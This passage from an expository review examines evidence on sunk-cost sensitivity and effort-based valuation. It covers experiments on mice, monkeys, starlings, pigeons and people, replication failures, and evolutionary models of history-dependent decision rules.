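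Watzek and Brosnan therefore made a second comparison, closer to the one in Restaurant Row. With the same time remaining, monkeys were more likely to finish a seven-second trial than a five-second one, and in the longer trial they had already tracked for two seconds more. But the monkeys did not have the same information in the two cases. When two seconds remain in a seven-second trial, the monkey has tracked for five seconds and can work out that exactly two are left. At the same point in a five-second trial, it has tracked for three seconds and, as far as it can tell, could have either two or four left, an average of three. A forward-looking monkey would therefore also be more willing to finish the longer trial. The gray backgrounds do not solve this problem, because the screen is the same light gray in both kinds of trial until five seconds have passed.

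### Lever presses and sandy food

Schneider, Ballintyn and colleagues (2021), in *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, gave ten thirsty mice a choice of two levers. One delivered a small amount of water after a fixed number of presses, either 6 or 12. The other delivered two or five times as much, but the number of presses it required rose by one each time the mouse earned a reward. The mice began each session on the second lever and switched to the first as that number grew.

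The sensible time to switch is when both rewards give the same amount per press. If the large reward is twice the small one and the small one takes 6 presses, that happens when the large one takes 12. If the large reward is five times the small one and the small one takes 12 presses, it happens when the large one takes 60. The mice switched later when the large reward was worth more. On a measure of average reward per press, they scored 83 to 92 percent of the best possible.

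Those scores overstate how well the mice chose in some conditions. With the five-to-one reward and the 12-press lever, a simulated mouse that chose at random scored 92 percent, while the real mice scored 88. The real mice did beat random choice with the two-to-one reward and the 6-press lever, scoring 90 percent against 60.

Schneider and colleagues found that sensitivity to sunk costs contributed to the mice's losses, but almost vanished when the large reward was least attractive and the small one took few presses. If the same mice show the effect at some press requirements and not others, it is unlikely to be a fixed trait that governs all their choices. Uncertainty could also contribute, because although the number of presses required for the large reward rose in a regular way, no falling tone indicated how many remained. If a mouse lost count, the presses it remembered making would be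 a reason to think the water was close.

In a field study published in 2025, wild long-tailed macaques in Thailand kept washing sandy food after further washing did little good. This over-persistence is weak evidence of sunk-cost sensitivity. A monkey may not be able to tell how much sand is left, and because grit damages teeth, a few extra seconds of washing could be a sensible precaution. To show that past effort matters, an experimenter would need to compare monkeys holding equally sandy food after different amounts of washing.

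## The case that animals learn to value rewards by the need or effort behind them

The mice and monkeys described so far had to decide whether to continue something they had started. Kacelnik and his collaborators study choices in which the animal has invested nothing in either option, and they find that its history still affects what it chooses. In their view, an animal learns to value an option by how much the food benefited it at the time, and later chooses by that value even if its needs have changed. They call this state-dependent valuation learning.

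Kacelnik and colleagues trace part of the idea to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who wrote in 1738 that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. They add that paupers can become rich and rich men poor, which raises the question of whether someone who learned a thing's value while poor is still guided by that value after becoming rich.

Suppose a food pellet is worth 10 to a hungry starling and 4 to a well-fed one. The starling learns that a red key gives a pellet when it is hungry and that a green key gives one when it has just eaten, so it stores a value of 10 for red and 4 for green. When it later sees both keys together, a pellet from either key is worth the same to it. A forward-looking starling would be indifferent, but one that relies on stored values will peck red.

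Many researchers who study human decisions think instead that people construct their preferences when they choose by comparing the options' features. A starling that chose this way would remember that each key gives the same food after the same delay, and would have no reason to prefer either.

### Meeting the options one at a time

The experiments share a design. In training, the experimenter offers each option alone, and the animal is always hungrier, or has worked harder, when it gets one option than when it gets the other. Then the experimenter offers both together. The animal is now equally hungry whichever it picks, and neither option requires the earlier work.

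Zentall (2013) reports in *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort* that 83 percent of the starlings in the 2002 flight experiment preferred the color that had followed 16 flights over the color that had followed 4.

Hunger has a similar effect. Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005), in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, trained starlings on one option when they were hungry and on another after feeding them. When both gave food after 10 seconds, the birds strongly preferred the one they had learned about while hungry. Their hunger at the time of the choice made no difference.

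Pompilio and Kacelnik also measured the strength of this preference. In other treatments, the option from the hungry sessions took 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds to deliver food, while the other still took 10. The preference weakened as the delay grew, and at 17.5 seconds the birds were indifferent. Past hunger had offset 7.5 extra seconds of waiting, so the birds would accept a longer wait for the option from the hungry sessions, even though they remembered how long each option took.

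Kacelnik and his collaborators have found the same pattern in animals only distantly related to birds. Data replotted in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* show that banded tetras, a small freshwater fish, preferred the option they had learned about when deprived of food, whether or not they were deprived when tested. *State-dependent learned valuation drives choice in an invertebrate* (Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer, 2006) extended the finding to grasshoppers, which this literature often calls locusts. A grasshopper seems unlikely to need to justify its past hardships, so a simple learning process is the more plausible explanation.

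An experiment with pigeons provides a partly independent check. Zentall reports that Vasconcelos and Urcuioli trained pigeons to peck one color on days when they were hungry and another on days when they were less hungry. The birds later preferred the first color at both hunger levels. Vasconcelos and Urcuioli had no stake in showing that animals generally prefer rewards that take more effort, since they had already failed to find that preference in pigeons that worked for food.

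Hunger at the time of choice may still affect how consistently animals choose. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, had six marmosets choose between pairs of five foods when they were sated, moderately hungry and hungry. Their rankings of the foods did not differ reliably across these states, but hungry monkeys chose more consistently, rarely preferring one food to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Each monkey made only 20 choices in each state, so Yamada could have missed modest changes in preference. The experiment also did not vary how hungry the monkeys were when they first learned about the foods, which is what matters most to Kacelnik and colleagues.

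### From a stored value to a choice

If a starling only looks up stored values, its behavior toward each option alone should predict its choice between two. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) tested this using reaction times in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*. Starlings peck sooner at options they value more, though their speed varies from one occasion to the next. The researchers propose that when two options appear together, each triggers its own response independently, and the bird takes whichever option triggers the faster response on that occasion.

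The researchers trained starlings in two settings, each with two different symbols shown one at a time. In the first setting, one symbol gave food after 5 seconds and the other after 10. In the second, the delays were 10 and 20 seconds. Two symbols therefore had the same 10-second delay, but one was the worse option in its setting and the other was the better one.

When seven of the birds later chose between these two symbols, they picked the one that had been the better option 69.7 percent of the time. A simulation that drew reaction times at random from the single-symbol trials predicted 70.3 percent. The simulation was less accurate when the birds chose between the 5-second symbol and the better 10-second one. It predicted that they would pick the 10-second symbol 37.9 percent of the time, but they picked it 19.8 percent of the time.

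The experimenters tested whether the birds preferred one 10-second symbol because they remembered its delay as shorter. They sometimes left a symbol lit for a minute and gave no food. Pecking peaked near 10 seconds for both symbols, so the birds expected food at the same time from each, even though they preferred one.

If the faster response wins, animals should choose between two options at least as quickly as they respond to one, because slow responses tend to lose. If they compared the options before acting, choosing should take longer. Kacelnik and colleagues cite four studies that found shorter times for choices and two that found no difference. They accept that people may deliberate when comparing things such as the descriptions of two houses.

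These results are good evidence that starlings form their preferences before they face a choice, but weaker evidence that need determines those preferences, because the experimenters did not vary hunger or work between the two settings. The value a starling stores for a reward seems to depend on what else was available as well as on the bird's own condition.

### A rival account from pigeons

A pigeon should choose a color that leads to 1 peck over a color that leads to 20. In *"Work ethic" in pigeons*, Clement, Feltus and colleagues (2000) put the work before the colors instead. Eight pigeons pecked a white circle either once or 20 times, and then two colors appeared on side keys. One pair of colors appeared after 1 peck and a different pair after 20. Choosing the correct color in either pair brought the same food after the same delay.

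In the test, the pigeons chose between the two correct colors, and 69 percent of the time they picked the one that had followed 20 pecks. Their preference did not differ significantly between tests that began with 20 pecks, one peck or none. They also chose between the two incorrect colors, which had never brought food, and 84 percent of the time they picked the one from the 20-peck pair. Clement and colleagues suggest that some of a correct color's value had passed to the incorrect color beside it.

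Zentall explains these preferences by within-trial contrast, the idea that an animal values a reward by how much it improves on the moment before. Suppose the pigeon's state has a value of 0 at the start of each trial, one peck lowers it to −1, and 20 pecks lower it to −5. If the colored signal for food then raises it to 10 in both cases, the improvement is 11 after one peck and 15 after 20. The pigeon associates the larger improvement with the color that followed more work.

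Friedrich and Zentall found a similar shift with places instead of colors. Pigeons had to peck 30 times for food from the feeder they liked less, but only once for food from the other. Over training, their preference for the less popular feeder rose by 20.5 percent. In a control group, in which 30 pecks led to either feeder equally often, it rose by 0.5 percent.

A simpler explanation is that 20 pecks take longer than one, so pigeons may value the color that follows them only because it appears when most of the wait for food is over. Singer, Berry and Zentall therefore made the two kinds of trial equally long. In one, the pigeon had to peck after 20 seconds, and in the other it had to refrain from pecking for 20 seconds. Pigeons differed in which they preferred, but 63.2 percent of the time they chose the color that had followed the requirement they liked less. The more a bird preferred one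 requirement, the less it liked the color that followed it.

### Work, waiting and the threat of work

Both accounts predict that hunger and hard work will raise the value of a reward, but they differ on waiting. Animals generally prefer short delays, so the contrast account predicts that a long wait should make the signal for food a greater relief and raise its value. If value depends on the animal's need for food, waiting should matter much less, because a bird that sits still for a few seconds uses little energy.

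Aw, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik compared waiting with work in 2011, in experiments that Kacelnik and colleagues summarize. In two of them, starlings learned about options that followed different delays, and showed no preference when they could later choose without waiting. In a third, the options followed different numbers of flights, and the birds preferred those that had taken more work. These results are the best evidence that the starlings' preference depends on need. Anyone who explains them by contrast has to explain why the birds found the flights, but not the delays, unpleasant enough to affect their choices.

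Zentall's own experiments suggest one answer. When pigeons could not tell that a six-second delay was coming, they showed no preference for the color that followed it. When a line on the key warned them, they chose that color 65.4 percent of the time. When the unpleasant event was instead the absence of food that the birds received on other trials, they again had no preference without a warning, but with one they chose the color that followed the absence of food 66.7 percent of the time. Zentall concludes that the animal may have to anticipate the unpleasant event while it is working. If the starlings could not anticipate their delays, contrast might also predict indifference. But Zentall proposed this condition to explain a result that the original theory had not predicted, so it needs an independent test in starlings.

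Another pigeon experiment supports the contrast explanation. Clement and Zentall showed pigeons one of two lines, each of which required 10 pecks. On some trials, the birds then had to peck 30 more times for food after one line, but only once more after the other. On the remaining trials, a different pair of colors followed each line instead. The pigeons preferred the correct color from the pair that followed the line with the threat of 30 more pecks, choosing it 66.5 percent of the time. Because they had done equal work before seeing either pair, relief can explain this preference but a difference in energy cannot.

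A broader version of the need account might also explain it. Aw and colleagues wrote that an option's value may depend on the "experienced fitness or hedonic change at the time of acting". "Hedonic" means related to pleasure, so relief would count as well as physical benefit. But the broader version makes the two accounts hard to tell apart, and it raises the question of why the delays did not make food more pleasant for the starlings.

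### The failed replications

The pigeon evidence for contrast is less convincing because other laboratories have not reliably reproduced the basic effect. Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf (2007), in *Failure to Replicate the "Work Ethic" Effect in Pigeons*, report six unsuccessful attempts. Clement and colleagues had also found no systematic preference in their own preliminary experiment. They suspected that the birds had not learned to compare two colors because they had seen only one at a time in training, so they changed the procedure.

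Zentall argues that the effect can take up to 60 extra training sessions to appear, although Clement and colleagues had found it after 20. Vasconcelos and Urcuioli (2009), in *Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons*, gave their birds at least 60 extra sessions. They used the original procedure in one experiment and a procedure similar to the one used with the starlings in another. Neither experiment produced a significant preference for the color that followed more work.

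Zentall replies that some of these experiments were too small. In one that failed to find the effect after long training, only four pigeons were tested, and they chose the high-effort color about 62 percent of the time, not far below the 69 percent in the original experiment. Zentall also suggests that birds with earlier experience of scarce rewards may not find 20 pecks very unpleasant.

Four birds are too few to show that an effect is absent, but the original study's eight birds are not many either. If the original result was partly luck, that would explain the failures to replicate it without assuming that the effect requires special conditions. Pigeons may have a small preference for rewards that follow pecking, but the evidence does not support treating that preference as dependable.

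The need account may explain the difference between pigeons and starlings. Pecking a key 20 times takes little energy compared with flying back and forth 16 times, so it may hardly change how much a pigeon benefits from the food. That would also fit the finding that pigeons prefer a color they learned about when hungry. A good test would be to make pigeons fly for their food.

Training may matter as well. In *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2016), no pigeon without relevant experience came to prefer a key that required more work, but some pigeons did after certain kinds of training. A pigeon that has learned that more work brings more food might treat hard work as a sign of a large reward. This would be a reasonable inference from its past, and it wouldn't depend on hunger or relief.

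### Evidence from rodents and ants

Zentall describes an experiment by Johnson and Gallagher in which mice at first preferred glucose to polycose, another carbohydrate. The experimenters then raised the number of lever presses required for polycose from one to 15. When they later offered both foods, the mice preferred polycose. The mice also worked harder to hear the sound that had accompanied it, even though no food followed. Zentall notes, however, that it is hard to find two foods whose appeal will not change with experience for other reasons.

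Hunger during learning also affects how much mice value a food. In *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018), mice changed how much they valued sucrose after tasting it while hungrier than they had been in training. This fits the idea that an animal learns a food's value by eating it in a particular state. But the experiment tracked the value of only one food, so it did not test whether mice prefer one of two identical foods because of their history with it.

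Ants also judge food by comparison. *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* (2019) describes ants that learned to associate one scent with weak sugar water and another with strong, then followed one of these scents to a solution of intermediate strength. According to Kuo and Chiao's summary in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish* (2020), ants that expected poor food accepted medium food more readily than ants that expected medium food. Because the ants compared the food with what they expected and did no extra work for it, the result supports contrast in general, not an effect of effort.

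Cuttlefish usually choose two shrimps over one, but in Kuo and Chiao's experiment they chose one over two after six rewards for choosing one shrimp over none. Kuo and Chiao call this learned valuation, but say the simplest explanation is that the animals repeated a choice that had just earned them food. The starling experiments avoid this problem because the birds learned about both options and got food from each.

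### Rewards without the work

Effort that an animal still has to make lowers the value of food, even for roundworms, so these findings don't mean that animals like to work. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (2025), roundworms chose between normal bacteria and elongated bacteria that were equally nutritious but harder to eat. They preferred the normal bacteria when both were equally dense, and switched only when the elongated ones were twice as dense. The starlings' preference concerned effort they had already made and did not have to repeat.

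Kacelnik and colleagues object to the label "work ethic" because their birds chose to "get for free" what they had previously worked hard to obtain. If the birds had wanted to work, they would have chosen to make the 16 flights.

Animals can also learn to work harder, but this differs from learning to value a reward by the effort behind it. *The pleasure of effort* (2025) describes experiments in which rats and children rewarded for a hard task later persisted longer than those rewarded for an easy one. Psychologists call this learned industriousness, and one explanation is that effort itself becomes rewarding because rewards have so often followed it. Studies of learned industriousness test whether an animal does more work, while the starling experiments test which reward it takes when no work is required.

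*Macphail (1987) Revisited* treats persisting in a failing course as a separate bias, but a stored value could still contribute to over-persistence. A mouse that learned about banana pellets when very hungry might overvalue them and wait too long. But because the stored value is attached to the pellets, it would be the same whether the mouse had already waited 5 seconds or 15. It could not by itself explain why mice with the same time remaining seem less likely to quit when they have waited longer. Those mice had also been waiting, not working, and past waiting did not make the starlings value a reward more.

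## The human evidence that effort adds value

People, like starlings, often seem to value things more after working or suffering for them. Psychologists usually attribute this to self-image, because people don't want to believe that they went through hardship for something that wasn't worth it. But relief and learned associations, which can explain much of the animal evidence, can also explain some of the human results.

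### A harsh test for a dull group

People who accept a harsh initiation may have wanted to join more than others did, which could explain why they like the group more afterwards. To exclude this explanation, Aronson and Mills randomly assigned 63 college women to three conditions in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959). All the women had volunteered for group discussions about sex. A third of them had to read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, supposedly to show that they could talk freely. Another third read five milder words, such as "virgin", and the rest read nothing.

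Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was a live meeting of her new group. It was really a recorded discussion of sexual behavior in animals, which Aronson and Mills had made as boring as they could. She rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales that ran from 0 to 15. Total ratings averaged 195 after the severe test, 171 after the mild test and 167 with no test. Only the severe test raised ratings significantly.

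Aronson and Mills had predicted this from cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, a woman could justify her embarrassment by telling herself either that the test had not been so bad or that the discussion was better than it sounded. Women who took the severe test found it too unpleasant to dismiss, so they raised their opinion of the discussion, while those who took the mild test had little to justify.

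Relief could produce the same ratings, because even a dull recording may seem pleasant after an ordeal, much as within-trial contrast predicts for pigeons. A woman might also have felt proud of passing a hard test, or the explicit passages might have made her more interested in the topic. In *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), Gerard and Mathewson replicated the experiment with changes to rule out several alternative explanations.

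Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a separate reward for completing the task. The reward gave them another reason to go through the initiation, so it should have changed how much they needed to justify doing so. The effect of severity depended on the reward, but a reward might also change how relieved people feel.

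Evidence from real initiations is mixed. *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, by Cimino and Thomas, followed six groups of recruits through a fraternity's initiation. The recruits completed five surveys over ten weeks, according to The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022). Harsher treatment went with slightly more solidarity, but having fun mattered far more. The recruits rated the harshness themselves, which could hide an effect, because dissonance theory predicts that some people will justify an ordeal by deciding it was mild. By contrast, Newswise's *Study Shows How and Why Hazing Works* reports the researcher Keating's finding that initiates who went through harsher hazing saw group members as more attractive and competent.

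### Dissonance in 39 laboratories

The largest experiment on dissonance tested a different prediction, that people who freely argue against their own opinion will change it more than people who are told to, because they have no outside excuse for doing so. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. One group was asked to write arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition, and reminded that they could refuse. A second group was told to write the same arguments without this reminder, and a third wrote about something neutral.

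Support for the policy differed by only 0.03 standard deviations between people who had received the reminder and people who had not, and the difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Vaidis and colleagues had based their design on a 1983 experiment that found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations with ten people in each group.

Writing the arguments after the reminder increased support for the policy by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the neutral group. Participants may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons for it. They also felt more uncomfortable than the neutral group, but those who felt most uncomfortable supported the policy least. We would not expect this if discomfort had changed their minds, although the policy's strongest opponents may have disliked the task most.

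Critics objected that people who got no reminder still felt fairly free to refuse, so they may have needed to justify their arguments too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that researchers had interpreted nine earlier studies as support for the theory even though people who got no reminder in those studies felt even freer. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments, most with fewer than 25 people per group and none with plans registered in advance.

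The experiment by Sleegers and colleagues weakens the case for explaining Aronson and Mills's result by dissonance instead of relief. It does not test whether a harsh initiation makes people like a group, because none of the participants had to suffer to obtain anything. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory.

### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

Work can also affect how much people will pay. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had 52 students either assemble a plain IKEA storage box or inspect a finished one. Each student then bid on the box, and the experimenters drew a price at random. Anyone who bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price, so students had no reason to bid less than they thought it was worth. The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents.

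In a second experiment, people folded paper frogs and cranes and bid an average of 23 cents for their own work. Other people bid 5 cents for the same objects and 27 cents for ones made by experts. Norton and colleagues also asked another 14 students to fold cranes, and these students expected other students to bid about as much as they had bid themselves.

People often value things more just because they own them, or because they have handled them and know them well. Norton and colleagues tested these explanations with small Lego sets. They paired up 118 students, gave each student a set, and had each bid on both sets in the pair. Some students got a set already built, some built theirs, and some built theirs and then took it apart.

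| What the student did | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it already built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who had built a set and left it intact bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. Ownership alone made little difference, as the first row shows. Familiarity cannot explain the result either, because the students who took their sets apart had spent the most time with them and knew just as well how the pieces fitted together. Builders also bid more than the other groups for their partner's set, so building may have made Lego more attractive in general. But that does not explain why they preferred their own set.

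Finishing the work also seems to matter. In a last experiment with 39 students, those who assembled a whole IKEA box bid $1.46, while those who had to stop before the last two steps bid 59 cents. Norton and colleagues suggest that completing a task makes people feel competent, and that the finished object is evidence of their competence. But an unfinished box is also a slightly worse product. And because nobody in this experiment received a finished box without working on it, we can't tell whether unfinished work adds less value than finished work or none at all.

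Norton and colleagues cite the starlings as evidence that effort adds value for animals too. Simple learning could explain part of the pattern, including why finishing matters. The starlings' flights always led to food, and an animal whose work leads to nothing gets no reward to value. But the starlings learned over repeated trials, while people overvalued a paper crane after folding it once. Pride in their own competence explains people's overvaluation more easily than learning does.

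Pride may also affect choices between a person's own idea and a better one. In *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer (2018) gave 106 people a chance to win money in a test. Participants could use a solution they had developed or an alternative that was more likely to win, and most used their own. The researchers attribute this to a need to feel competent. Participants may also have overestimated their own solution's chance of winning, which could explain their choice even if they gave no weight to their past work.

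The importance of finishing limits what the IKEA effect can explain about persistence. If work adds value only on completion, the work done so far has not yet made an unfinished project more valuable to someone deciding whether to abandon it. That person may continue in order to enjoy having finished, but this satisfaction is a future benefit, which a forward-looking agent would also take into account.

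### The effort paradox

In 2018, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola used the term "effort paradox" for people's tendency to avoid effort yet also value it and its products. *Cognitive effort investment* describes how people generally prefer the less demanding of two options with the same reward, and find a reward less attractive when it requires effort. Part of the paradox disappears if we separate future effort from past effort, as the starling experiments did.

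Some people choose future effort they could avoid, but often for ordinary reasons. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, people strongly preferred an easy task to a difficult one. Some occasionally chose the difficult task, especially when it offered a larger reward, and how much the difficult task slowed them down helped predict this choice. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of the participants kept sorting numbers even when it earned them no extra money. In a questionnaire, participants said they found the task interesting, didn't want to sit idle, or wanted to stay in practice.

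People can also learn to like effort. *The pleasure of effort* describes experiments in which people did memory tasks of varying difficulty while researchers took cardiovascular measurements to gauge how hard they were trying. The researchers based rewards on this measured effort rather than on performance. People rewarded this way were later more willing to choose effortful tasks. This is a change in people's willingness to work, not in how much they value what they make, and learned industriousness is enough to explain it.

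Learning and relief explain less well why the effect of effort depends on who gets the reward. In Zheng and Tang's *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* (2026), 40 people rapidly pressed a button with their little finger to earn money for themselves or a stranger, while the researchers recorded a brain signal that tracks responses to reward. When the possible reward was large and would go to the stranger, the signal weakened as the work got harder. When it would go to the participants themselves, the signal tended to strengthen, though not quite significantly.

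Relief at finishing should be about the same whoever gets the money, so relief alone cannot explain these opposite trends. People must also have been responding to who would benefit. They may have been protecting their self-image, or they may just have resented working hard for a stranger. The signal is also only an indirect measure of how much they valued the money.

### Is sunk-cost bias one trait?

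Much of the research on human sunk-cost bias uses hypothetical scenarios like Arkes and Blumer's story about the radar-proof plane. Two recent studies suggest that these scenarios are not interchangeable measures of the same tendency, though researchers often treat them as if they were.

Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated three experiments in which Soman had reported that people care less about sunk time than sunk money. They registered their plan in advance and analyzed answers from 821 Americans. In one scenario, participants imagined choosing between a rock concert they would enjoy more and a play whose ticket they had invested more in. When the investment was money, 48.2 percent chose the play, compared with 13.3 percent when it was time. This supports Soman, although the original difference was larger (61.7 percent against 4.8 percent).

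A second scenario gave the opposite impression. The participants chose between finishing a rocket engine design and a solar-powered pump for a competition. Without any earlier investment, few chose the rocket engine. With one, many more did, whether they had invested time or money:

| Past investment | Chose rocket engine with no investment | Chose rocket engine after investing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7.1% | 34.5% |
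| Money | 10.9% | 31.0% |

Soman had found no effect of time in this scenario, but Petrov and colleagues found one at least as large as the effect of money. They also did not confirm Soman's finding that teaching people to think about time as economists do makes them more sensitive to sunk time. The average effect of past investment was clear in the rocket scenario, but whether time counts for less than money seems to depend on the scenario people are given.

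Białek and Biesiada (2025), in *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, asked whether people who honor sunk costs in one scenario also do so in others. They measured this consistency with omega, a statistic that is close to 1 when answers to different questions correlate strongly. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Omega was 0.57 for seven scenarios given to 198 people. For a more varied set of 12 scenarios given to another 197 people, it was below 0.35, whether the choices affected only the participant or someone else as well. Answers to a story about choosing between two ski trips were almost uncorrelated with answers to the airline story.

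Białek and Biesiada consider three explanations: the scenarios may measure a stable trait badly, different scenarios may involve different motives, or behavior may depend mainly on the situation. They favor the second explanation. For example, one person might finish a plane to look persistent, while another might take the worse ski trip to avoid feeling wasteful.

Their results cannot rule out bad measurement, because some of the scenarios are poor tests of sunk-cost sensitivity. In one, Acme Airlines must decide whether to spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that an employee has suggested. The company has spent nothing on that plane, so a person who says yes cannot be honoring a sunk cost. In another, a concert is canceled and the participant must decide whether to make the trip anyway. Someone who goes may want to see the city. Each person's answer depends on how much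 they like the option and any weight they give to the past, so answers could be inconsistent even if everyone had a stable λ.

Past investment can affect a group's average choice even if individuals are inconsistent from one situation to the next. Petrov and colleagues' rocket scenario is good evidence for an average effect, at least in hypothetical choices. But a λ estimated from one scenario may not predict what the same person will do in another, and little evidence supports treating sunk-cost bias as a single human trait. Białek and Biesiada hope that tasks with real investments, such as waiting for videos, will measure the bias better. Mice, rats and people show similar average effects in those tasks, but this doesn't show that individuals behave consistently, or that a person who waits too long for a video would also choose to finish the plane.

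## The case that history-dependent rules are good rules in nature

In the laboratory, a starling gains nothing by preferring a key it learned about while hungry, and may even wait longer for the same food. Kacelnik and colleagues think the preference is probably useful in the wild, where food tends to benefit a bird most when it is hungry or food is scarce. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues generalize this idea in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (2014). They call a decision rule ecologically rational if it fits the environment in which it evolved, even if it leads to errors elsewhere.

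An animal inherits a rule and uses it in thousands of situations, so selection depends on how well the rule does overall. A rule that fails in rare situations can still spread if it works in common ones. Selection may therefore not remove the Concorde fallacy, although Dawkins and Carlisle argued that it does because the fallacy leads to worse decisions. An experiment may put the animal in one of the rare situations where the rule fails on every trial.

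### When a rough guide beats exact assessment

A rule may also succeed because it is cheap to use. Suppose that assessing a situation exactly costs an animal k in time, energy or danger. It could instead rely on a proxy, a cue that costs nothing but leads to the wrong choice in a share q of cases, with an average loss of L each time. The proxy is better when

q × L < k

Suppose an animal loses 1 unit whenever it assesses its options exactly, and 10 units in the 5 percent of cases where a proxy fails. With the proxy, it loses an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units per decision, so it should use the proxy. It should switch to exact assessment if the proxy fails more than 10 percent of the time. If an experimenter makes the proxy fail on every trial, the animal will lose 10 units each time, even though the rule served it well before.

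Past investment could be such a proxy, because it usually rises with a brood's prospects. Dawkins later gave the same kind of explanation for the digger wasps' behavior.

This defense works less well for the mice in Restaurant Row. A tone signals how long they still have to wait, and they use it, so assessing the future takes them very little effort. When k is this close to zero, even a proxy that rarely fails is a worse choice than assessing the future directly. To defend the mice's behavior, we would have to suppose that they inherited a rule suited to places without such signals and cannot turn it off.

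### Body fat as a memory

In *Trust your gut* (2018), Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues compared a proxy with exact learning in a simulated winter of 2,000 time steps, each roughly an hour. At each step, an animal chose how hard to forage. Foraging harder brought more food but also more danger from predators. Good and bad spells each lasted 100 steps on average. An animal foraging as hard as it could found food 70 percent of the time in good spells and 30 percent in bad ones.

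Some simulated animals used Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability, to estimate current conditions from all their past successes and failures. Others relied only on their energy reserves, which rise when food is plentiful and fall when it is scarce. The two groups' chances of surviving the winter differed by only 0.04 percent, and by less than 1 percent under most other settings. The Bayesian animals had a clear advantage only when spells lasted about 20 steps and differed greatly in how much food they offered, because reserves then changed too slowly to be a good guide.

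Higginson and colleagues note that nobody can yet measure how much of a burden Bayesian learning places on a real animal. Their result shows that it usually does little better than the proxy, so a small extra burden would make the proxy better.

They also simulated animals that always knew the current conditions but had evolved where conditions changed at a different rate. Because these animals misjudged how long the conditions would last, they sometimes did worse than animals that relied on their reserves. A laboratory can create the same problem for an animal that perceives its present situation accurately.

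*Evolution of a flexible rule for foraging that copes with environmental variation* describes a simulation in which more sensitive rules used more energy. The rule that evolved was close to the best possible when food was scarce. When food was plentiful, it hardly responded to changes in supply, and animals stored much more energy than they should have. This fits the calculation above, since an animal can get by with a crude rule where errors do it little harm.

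### Learning more from a meal when hungry

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2012) applied this approach to the starlings' preference in *The ecological rationality of state-dependent valuation*. Fawcett and colleagues explain that the preference can evolve where conditions alternate slowly between rich and poor, and the best food source differs between the two. An animal cannot perceive the conditions directly, but its reserves are usually low when conditions are poor. Choosing correctly matters most in poor conditions, so the animal does best if food eaten when its reserves are low has a stronger effect on what it learns.

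Suppose flowers give a bird 10 units of food a day in rich spells and 1 in poor spells, while seeds give 6 and 3. If rich and poor spells are equally common, flowers average 5.5 and seeds 4.5. A bird that learned these averages would always choose flowers, and might starve in a poor spell. If the bird instead gave triple weight to food eaten while hungry, flowers would score 10 + 3 × 1 = 13 and seeds 6 + 3 × 3 = 15, so it would choose seeds. It would lose four units a day when food was plentiful and gain two when it was close to starving, which could easily be worthwhile.

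This bird never works out which conditions it is in. Higginson and colleagues suggest that state-dependent valuation may be part of a simple rule like this, for animals that do best by acting the same way in all conditions.

The rule stops working if conditions change too fast for reserves to reflect them, or if hunger is unrelated to the food source. Experimenters create the second condition by feeding a starling before it learns about one key but not before it learns about the other.

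### Slowing down when rewards get worse

In 2013, McNamara, Fawcett and Houston modeled how hard an animal should work when conditions change. The animal in their model knows whether conditions are good or bad now, but has to estimate from experience how often they change.

If bad spells have a one in five chance of ending on any given day in one habitat and a one in fifty chance in another, they last 5 days on average in the first and 50 in the second. An animal with enough fat for ten days could rest through 89 percent of bad spells in the first habitat but only 18 percent in the second. An animal that has mostly known good conditions is probably in the first habitat, so it can rest and avoid predators. One that has mostly known bad conditions has to keep foraging.

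The model therefore predicts that animals used to rich rewards will work less for poor ones than animals that have never had anything better. The University of Bristol's statement about the research, *Why animals compare the present with the past* (2013), compares this prediction with experiments from the 1940s, in which rats used to large amounts of food ran more slowly for small amounts than rats that had always received small amounts. The model also predicts the opposite effect when conditions improve, and experimenters have found this in several species.

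In the standard laboratory test, past conditions do not help an animal predict future ones, so a rat that slows down because better conditions usually return only delays its food.

This model could explain why animals respond to contrasts, but it doesn't clearly explain why a mouse becomes less likely to quit the longer it waits. If anything, it predicts that an animal used to better rewards will put less effort into a poor one.

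### Judging a rule over a lifetime

Fawcett and colleagues attribute these effects to the fact that conditions in nature vary but tend to persist for a while. They argue that this same pattern can favor animals that act as if they were too optimistic.

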